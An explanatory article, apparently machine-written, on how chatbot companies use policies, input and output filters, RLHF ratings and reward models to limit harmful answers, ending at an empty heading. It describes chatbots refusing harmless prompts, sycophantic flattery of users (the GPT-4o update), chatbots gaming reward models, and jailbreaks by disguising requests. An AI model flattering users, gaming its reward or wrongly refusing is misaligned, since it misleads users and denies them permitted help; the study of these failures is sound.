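# How user ratings and content filters are used to keep chatbots from producing and spreading harmful answers

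## Where a harmful chatbot answer can be stopped

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. It relies on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. These pieces, called tokens, are usually short words or fragments of longer ones. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Because the answer is built one token at a time, the company can cut it off at any point.

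The model learns from an enormous body of text that includes weapon recipes, abuse and bad medical advice, and without further work it can produce more of the same. Companies try to prevent this mainly by training the model further on people's ratings of its answers and by running filters, which are separate programs that score prompts (the user's requests) and answers for harm and can block them. They also use several smaller controls. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this layering "defence-in-depth". Each layer misses some harmful content, and the hope is that another layer will catch it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters on both prompts and answers.

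### The written policy

Raters and filters both sort answers into acceptable and unacceptable, so they first need written rules for telling the two apart. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits users from using the company's products for threats or harassment, promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, terrorism or weapons, sexual violence, fraud or impersonation, or sexual material involving children. Users also may not build tools that give others advice requiring a professional licence unless a licensed professional is involved. A separate document, the Model Spec, covers the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

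A list of forbidden topics is of limited use to a rater, because most of these topics have legitimate uses. Nearly everyone who asks which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed, for example, wants to avoid an accident. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a standard test of chatbot safety from the industry association MLCommons, separates acceptable from unacceptable answers within each topic. For violent crime, weapons and self-harm, an answer may describe the subject but may not enable, encourage or endorse the act. It may include common knowledge unless the user shows malicious intent, but it may not assemble available facts into a plan of action. A warning about which cleaners to keep apart is therefore acceptable, but a procedure for filling a room with gas is not. Raters should lean towards calling truly ambiguous cases benign.

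Raters all have to apply the same rules because Ghosh and colleagues use their labels to build and check an automatic evaluator. If one rater thinks all talk of poisons is dangerous, that opinion ends up in the evaluator. Anthropic put the policy into its filters more directly. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company wrote plain-language rules about what to allow (college chemistry homework) and what to stop (making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention), then generated artificial training examples from those rules.

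The drawback is that any gap in the policy recurs everywhere the policy is applied. Dangerous falsehoods are probably the most poorly covered. The *AILuminate* rules cover defamation, meaning false statements likely to damage a living person's reputation. But for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, raters check only whether the answer carries a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true, so an answer that gives the wrong dose would pass if it also suggested seeing a doctor.

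Models also do not always follow written rules. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Not all of GPT-5.4 Thinking's failures were harmful, because the test also covers qualities such as tone and personality. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the document and that no training process covers every situation people bring to a chatbot.

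### Who comes to harm

Some users deliberately seek harmful material. Their prompts often reveal this intent, so filters, refusals and account bans are better suited to this situation than to any other. But these users, unlike others, also try to evade those measures. Ghosh and colleagues test with two kinds of user, one who asks outright and one who knows a little about chatbot safety and disguises the request with a misleading story, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A disguise that succeeds is called a bypass, or jailbreak.

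Other users ask in good faith and come to harm because they believe the answer, and their prompts may contain nothing for a filter to catch. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. It agreed with and flattered users even when this was untruthful or against their interests, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that nobody stopped the update because the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, and no launch test tracked sycophancy. A chatbot can also do harm by what it leaves out. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing by the US Congress's auditing agency, counts content as inadvertently harmful when a system fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. Better training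 can do more to prevent such answers than a filter that looks for forbidden requests.

Chatbot answers can also harm people who took no part in the conversation, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake nude or a pensioner who gets a well-written scam email. The user who requested the image or email may be entirely satisfied with it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, warns that without safeguards the image generator's realism could make deepfakes more convincing, including political and sexual images of real people. The victim can't rate the image and may learn of it only once it is circulating.

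Real cases do not always fit into just one of these groups. A person searching for a method of suicide is both seeking harmful material and at risk from it, and a flat refusal may be a poor response. A user's intent can also take several messages to become clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation does.

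### One request from typing to display

Companies apply the earliest control before anyone uses the chatbot, by removing some material from the training text. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists child sexual abuse material as one thing the company filters out. The model then goes through further training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. All of this is finished before a user asks the question about cleaning products, and the model's tendencies stay fixed until the next update.

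When a user sends a question, the software places it after the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to the chatbot. The company can change these instructions without retraining the model, even in the middle of a conversation. For example, if a user seems to be generating spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's response, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

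An input filter checks the prompt. Most filters are classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. Typically the classifier gives the prompt a score, say 0.83 for violence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company picks a threshold above which the filter acts. The filter would block this prompt at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Blocking a worried parent's question about bleach is a false alarm, and letting through a prompt from somebody planning a poisoning is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

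Filters miss a fair number of difficult cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which checks both prompts and answers, caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases in a test set and 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity cases, so it missed about one in five of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI built the set to be difficult and included borderline conversations, so the share of misses in everyday traffic could be quite different.

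If the prompt passes, the model may still refuse to answer because of its training. This refusal comes from the chatbot itself, not a filter. Choosing only between a full answer and a refusal works badly for questions like the one about cleaners, where a general answer is useful but a detailed one is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes an alternative called "safe completions", which bases training on the safety of the answer rather than on whether the user's intent is good or bad. The model can then list products that should never be combined and leave out anything that would help a poisoner.

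OpenAI tests models with the outer filters switched off to see how much this layer does by itself. It also estimates how often the model alone would give harmful answers in ordinary use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final answer to each, and graded those answers with software. It forecast about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy and about 70 of the rules on sexual content in every 100,000 conversation turns. OpenAI cautions that the automatic grading can be imprecise for such rare events. Even at these low rates, a service with very heavy traffic would produce many harmful answers for the remaining layers to deal with.

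An output filter checks what the model has written. It can catch a harmful answer to an innocent prompt, or a disguised request whose purpose becomes clear only in the answer. Because the answer appears token by token, the filter has to check it as quickly as it appears. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, small classifiers monitor the model's internal numerical states in high-risk areas. If these states suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

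The benefit of a second filter is clearer with images, because the company can check the finished picture before anyone sees it. OpenAI tested its image generator with prompts it had designed to break the rules. In standard mode, the generator made 3,112 images, 685 of which violated policy. The image filter alone would have caught 598 of the 685, and the prompt filter alone 529. Together they would have caught 658, including 60 that the image filter missed. Neither filter flagged the other 27.

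What the chatbot's interface displays also offers modest control over harmful answers. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic found that Claude might give outdated voting information and added a banner that pointed users to an authoritative source. ChatGPT shows local crisis services to users who seem to be in distress. OpenAI also hides certain sensitive content from users it believes are under 18.

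The rating buttons, usually a thumbs up and a thumbs down, are under the answer. Pressing one sends the company the user's judgement of the answer but leaves the text already on the screen unchanged.

Companies can also act after a chatbot has answered. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles violence. Software flags a conversation or an account, and trained staff read it in context. If they find a serious breach, they disable the account, which the user can appeal. When staff see an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if there are signs of acute distress. Some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, would look harmless one message at a time, so Anthropic also summarises many interactions and searches the summaries for patterns. People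 outside the company, such as the staff of a social media platform, can remove a harmful post. Watermarks and other marks of origin may help them recognise it, although Bengio and colleagues note that fairly simple editing can remove these marks.

### Slow controls, fast controls and copies

A filter acts on an answer before it appears or while it is still appearing, but doesn't change the model. If another user sends the same prompt, the model may write the same harmful answer, and the filter has to catch it again. Ratings have no effect until the model is trained on them. That training changes its answers even to millions of prompts that nobody rated, which makes ratings powerful but also spreads any mistakes in them widely.

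The sycophancy episode shows roughly how long different fixes take. OpenAI finished releasing the faulty update on Friday 25 April 2025, and the problem was clear by Sunday. That night, the company edited the system prompt to soften the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. This was quick only because an older model was ready to use. New training takes longer, and OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly a year.

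Once a user has pasted an answer into an email or saved an image to a phone, later ratings and filters cannot change that copy. Even within ChatGPT, where users can share a conversation by link, deleting the link does not delete the conversation from the history of anyone who has already imported it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*. Some developers also let anyone download a copy of the model itself by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that people can then run and modify the model without the developer's oversight, and that many have already retrained open models specifically to disable the safeguards.

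## Collecting ratings and training a chatbot on them

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to define a good answer, so RLHF uses comparisons. During training, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, who could not supply nearly enough scores by hand.

### Prompts and comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team made it from GPT-3, a model that simply continued whatever text it received. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. The team removed personal details and took at most 200 prompts from any one customer. About 40 hired raters first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, so that the chatbot's own answers would be good enough to rate. The raters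 then ranked four to nine of its answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking is efficient because ordering four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ordering nine gives 36.

Customers send few dangerous requests, so companies also pay raters to invent some. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two answers at every turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, to see how badly it would behave. The resulting data included examples of what to avoid but almost none of thoughtful replies to dangerous requests. Flat refusals scored very well, and early versions of the chatbot recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even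 slight displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have raters choose the better answer rather than the more harmful one.

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of downloadable models, the company's raters wrote a provocative prompt, picked the safer of two answers to it and marked how much better it was, from "significantly" to "negligibly". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, covering both helpfulness and safety.

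These judgements are noisy. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Raters also do little fact-checking. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. Raters can therefore prefer a well-written falsehood, which makes ratings a weak defence against bad advice.

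### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number. The standard formula turns two such scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted probability that the rater will choose A is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, e^−1.5 is about 0.22, and 1/1.22 gives about 82%. Training then penalizes the model by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.20 if the rater picked A and 1.70 if the rater picked B. After many thousands of comparisons, the kinds of answers that raters tend to choose get higher scores.

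The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, so a score means little unless it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes how this caused a problem. The researchers looked for difficult prompts by picking those with low average scores. Long conversations got low scores whatever their quality, and the method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

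Reward models are much better at detecting large differences between answers than small ones. Llama 2's safety reward model matched raters' choices on 94% of the pairs in which they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 55% of those in which the difference was negligible. Reward models can also give confident errors high scores. In one test, Anthropic's reward models scored a fluent but inaccurate account of US presidential elections well above an admission of ignorance.

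### Training against the score

The chatbot now answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A simpler method, which Meta used for the early versions of Llama 2's chatbot, generates several answers to each prompt and trains the chatbot to imitate the one with the highest score. This training takes little computing by the standards of the field. For InstructGPT, the reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the computing that went into GPT-3's original training.

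Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot's choice of words drifts away from where it started. Without some restraint, the chatbot may find odd answers that the reward model overrates. (Anthropic set its penalty so low that Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.)

Bai and colleagues tested when higher scores stop meaning better answers. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a chatbot against one of the two. Both reward models then scored the chatbot's answers. The scores matched until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, which suggests the chatbot was learning that model's mistakes.

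### Testing, release and the next round

The new chatbot goes through tests before release. At OpenAI, these include automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, and what the company calls "vibe checks", in which in-house experts talk with the chatbot. If the results look good, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. After release, users keep submitting ratings, and the company can begin another round of training.

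New rounds also need new ratings from hired raters, because a reward model goes out of date as the chatbot and its users change. At Meta, a reward model trained on comparisons up to November 2024 agreed with 62% of December's comparisons. When its training also included December's data, it agreed with 74%. Anthropic retrained its reward model and chatbot roughly weekly for about five weeks, and Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions.

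The reward model scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, a win rate well above the usual 50–65%. But in the live test, Meta's measure of how much people engaged with the chatbot fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

### Hired raters or users

Hired raters follow written instructions and will work through dangerous prompts on request. But they cost money, there are few of them, and they judge answers to questions they did not ask. Ouyang and colleagues' raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and to save money, most comparisons were judged by only one rater each.

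Collecting more opinions on each pair of answers may matter less for training than for testing. When Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair, reward models trained on one randomly chosen opinion per pair did about as well as those trained only on unanimous pairs. However, the improvement from training showed up only when they tested on unanimous pairs, because single opinions were too noisy. The raters were judging how engaging an answer was, and Nie and colleagues caution that factual questions may need stricter agreement.

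Users know what they wanted and don't have to be paid to rate answers, but hardly any of them leave ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) looked at Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) notes that the users who do rate are mostly very pleased or very displeased, and that a plain average of their ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points away from the true quality. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them press thumbs up, while 10% of the 200 dissatisfied users press thumbs down. The company receives 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, an approval rate of 29% for a chatbot that satisfied 80% of its users. Statistical methods can correct for this, but they need good information about who tends to rate. In simulations,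 corrections that started from weak assumptions were still off by 22 to 33 points.

### Pairs or single thumbs

In a pairwise comparison, both answers respond to the same prompt, so the rater's choice has to reflect some difference between them. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are easier to collect but are affected by everything else in the conversation. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict these ratings and found several problems. Users tended to skip the rating when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question and to press thumbs up on the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Users also often rated at the end of a chat, when people exchange pleasantries. The share of positive ratings varied by topic, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could rely on the topic instead of the quality of the answer. The predictor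 also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

A thumbs-down rarely shows what was wrong with an answer. The answer may have been false, insulting or too long, or the chatbot may have correctly refused to help with a crime. Users' next messages are more informative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of real chats and found that users often rephrase the request, point out an error or ask for missing detail. They had a stronger model use this feedback to rewrite the criticised answers, then trained a model on the results. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

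Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot for not refusing improper requests, and some encouraged it as part of an attempt to bypass its safeguards. A company that rewarded whatever users liked would therefore reward some of the answers it most wants to prevent.

### One reward or a separate one for safety

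Raters who give a single overall judgement need a rule for when the most helpful answer is also harmful. During InstructGPT's training, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first. Under such a rule, raters could give a high rating to detailed instructions for making a bomb.

Meta trained Llama 2 with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Bomb instructions that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety would therefore receive a reward of 0.05. Of the answers below the cut-off, 89% were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe answers, so it would not have been enough without the tags.

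Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety let a company give raters clear instructions for each task and adjust the balance later, but they require two sets of ratings. They may not be necessary. Bai and colleagues found that one reward model could learn both from mixed data, especially if it was large, though a model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. The advantage measured in Meta's tests was also small. On safety comparisons, the safety reward model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%, though the helpfulness model had also seen some safety data.

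A safety reward model can be trained on answers labeled one at a time rather than compared in pairs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, describes a safety reward model trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. The reward model can learn from these labels where the limit is, whereas comparing two dangerous answers establishes only which is less bad. But the labels don't distinguish between two safe answers when one handles a delicate question better.

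### People or a model as the judge

A language model can also do the rating. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human ratings for helpfulness but used a model's judgements for harmlessness. The instructions given to the model can be quite short. Under one set in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the model must say yes or no when asked whether a chatbot's answer is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives consequential advice "without modesty or care".

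DeepSeek used a model to compare answers for helpfulness. It averaged four separate judgements of each pair and kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than one point, which left 66,000. Few companies would pay people to judge every pair four times and then discard those with similar scores.

Model judges are cheap and spare people from reading disturbing material. When the policy changes, the company can rewrite the instructions and have the model judge everything again. The main risk is probably that the model's mistakes are consistent. Forty human raters will misread a rule in different ways, so some of their errors cancel out, but a model that misapplies the rule will do so in every similar case. Averaging four of its judgments won't help much. People still need to write the rules and check samples of the model's judgments.

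### How companies use user ratings

Despite their flaws, user ratings are useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot in a live test. The company assigns users to the versions at random, so both groups should contain about the same mix of harsh and generous raters. A difference in ratings is then evidence of a difference between the versions, even if neither average is accurate. However, the test shows only which version users like better, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in such a test.

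Ratings also help staff find bad answers. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals it watched in the days after releasing that update. The rating doesn't have to explain the problem, because a person can read the conversation. Reviewing failures can lead to specific fixes. Meta's character chatbots often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, so the team collected examples from live traffic and trained the chatbots on better answers. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. This approach catches only problems that somebody notices, and a user who believes an answer that gives the wrong dose has no reason to press thumbs down.

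Ratings are riskiest when used as a reward in training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes how the chatbot behaves. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback helps teach models to apply the Model Spec's principles. For the April 2025 update, the company added a reward based on this feedback. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

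### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of user ratings as a reward. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to attach a heart, called a Love reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of answers. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs up.

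The team trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart. The training set had a million answers, 10% of them with hearts so that the model would see enough examples. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, so Meta could use it to screen new versions before release.

Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight of this Love score. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3, both based on hired raters' comparisons. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts from real users.

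| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the Love score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is roughly 280 extra hearts per million answers. Users often give hearts at the end of a friendly chat, and the aggressive version learned to end chats. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

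Helpfulness scores fell, as the table shows, and safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions, so the claim in the paper's introduction that the method maintained helpfulness and safety is too favourable. The Love score sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people seldom send hearts after a refusal. Removing such cases from the training data with a safety classifier hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the penalties. The Love score was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

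Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, were more cautious. They judged predicted user ratings unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only as an extra score when selecting answers for the training set. Hired raters' comparisons remained the main reward.

### What the training did to harmful output

Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarising a given text. It improved much less on toxic language, producing about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language and no fewer when it didn't. When the prompt asked for toxic language, its outputs were considerably more toxic than GPT-3's, because Ouyang and colleagues had trained it to follow instructions.

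Ratings that dealt specifically with harm reduced harmful answers more. In Anthropic's experiments, people found it far easier to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot trained only on comparisons of helpfulness than from one also trained on comparisons of harmfulness. Toxic output from the largest Llama 2 model fell from 24.6% to 0.01% on a standard test, although that compares the untrained model with the finished chatbot, which was also trained to imitate safe answers written by people. Over several rounds of red-teaming and retraining, successful attacks on the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour.

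Meta also varied the amount of safety data while keeping the helpfulness data fixed. Safety scores rose steadily with more safety data and average helpfulness stayed level, but Meta's own reward models produced both scores. The chatbot wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. It refused a much larger share of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

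More recent results show that training with a safety reward does not guarantee safe answers. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 was also substantially less safe than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, so training for reasoning may have undone some of V3's safety. The paper attributes the harmful answers to a lack of extensive safety training, which suggests that 106,000 labelled prompts were not enough. Both studies compare whole models, which differ in many ways besides the ratings they were trained on.

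The clearest recent improvement is a drop in unnecessary refusals. Over the 15 versions of Meta's character chatbot, the share of its answers to real users' prompts that were wrongful refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%, according to an automatic grader. But on prompts from Meta's own testers, the rate rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions before settling at around 20%. Raters had marked false refusals throughout, so the team could notice when a version had become too cautious and correct the problem in later ones.

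## Keeping ratings from rewarding harmful answers

Raters can mark a needless refusal because they notice it at once, but many harmful answers don't seem harmful when raters judge them. The harm may come weeks later or fall on someone else.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he walked out of his sister's wedding after an argument, and asks whether he was right. One answer might praise him for standing up for himself. Another might point out that his sister may have felt humiliated and suggest that he call her. He will probably enjoy the first answer more, and a thumbs up for it would be sincere. If he and his sister then stop speaking, he is unlikely to go back and change the rating, and his sister can't rate the answer.

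### How people rate flattering answers

Experiments confirm that people tend to rate such praise highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a version that endorsed what they had done, and the rest got one that disapproved. Those who got the endorsing version rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

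The other two experiments used written scenarios in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects on people's judgement were larger. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Participants trusted an answer less if they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. (A preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), had already reported two of the three experiments. The comparison of human and AI authorship came later.)

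One weakness is that the alternative to flattery was disapproval, so some of the difference in ratings may come from people's dislike of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact slightly lower than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

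In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This makes it doubtful that letting users pick a chatbot's personality would solve the problem.

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examined over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers used a model to flag conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In one common type, Claude wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Flagged conversations got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

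However, the share of positive ratings was well below average where there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words or moral verdicts, which they often regretted. Some users who had sent messages Claude had written said things like "it wasn't me". But when users had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory, ratings stayed above average, presumably because most of these users still believed it. The data can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

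Raters do not always favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers agreed with the user in three public datasets of human comparisons. In the crowdworker data that Bai and colleagues collected for Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable, since the gap was often largest where the user was right.

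A preference for agreement is more worrying when the user is wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favor of answers that agreed more was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by people in five countries that was designed to study diverse values, the gap was minus 2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred the answers that agreed less. The collections also contain different questions and answers, so the choice of raters may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a company probably has some control over whether its ratings reward flattery, because it chooses the raters and what they judge.

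### How training enlarges a small preference

A slight preference for agreement among raters can produce a large change in the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In a simplified case, where all answers that agree with a user's false claim get one score and all answers that correct it get another, their result reduces to:

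odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × score gap)

The score gap is how much higher the reward model scores agreement than correction, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If a chatbot agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before this training, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. With a score gap of 0.5 and β at 2, training raises the odds to 0.68, so the chatbot agrees 40% of the time. With β at 4, it agrees 65% of the time, although the raters' preference has not changed.

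If a chatbot almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, training has little agreement to amplify, so the risk is greatest on questions where the chatbot already answers inconsistently. The average score can also mislead, because when training optimises strongly for high scores, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score has much the same effect. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward models commonly scored agreement above correction, and the chatbots' behaviour shifted in every set-up.

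### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The update combined the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI did not disclose how much weight the ratings carried, so it is unknown exactly how much they contributed.

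The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked as good as the live test. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated news report, says staff called this version HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed. They thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language, and they opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Either way, OpenAI chose good numbers over the testers' impressions. The company says it relied on positive user signals, while the technology news site The Decoder reports that management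 put engagement first. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call".

The March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder, so the rollback removed the worst behaviour but not the underlying tendency.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let users choose between personalities. Three days later, it said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if live tests looked good. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and would take hands-on testing more seriously, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and let volunteers try some new versions early.

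In October 2025, OpenAI added stricter safeguards to GPT-5 and brought back customisable personalities and a warmer tone, The Decoder reports. The personalities fulfil one promise, but a warmer tone could easily work against the others. It is harder to check whether OpenAI now blocks launches when testers have doubts, because outsiders seldom hear about versions that a company decides not to release.

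### Training on simulated users

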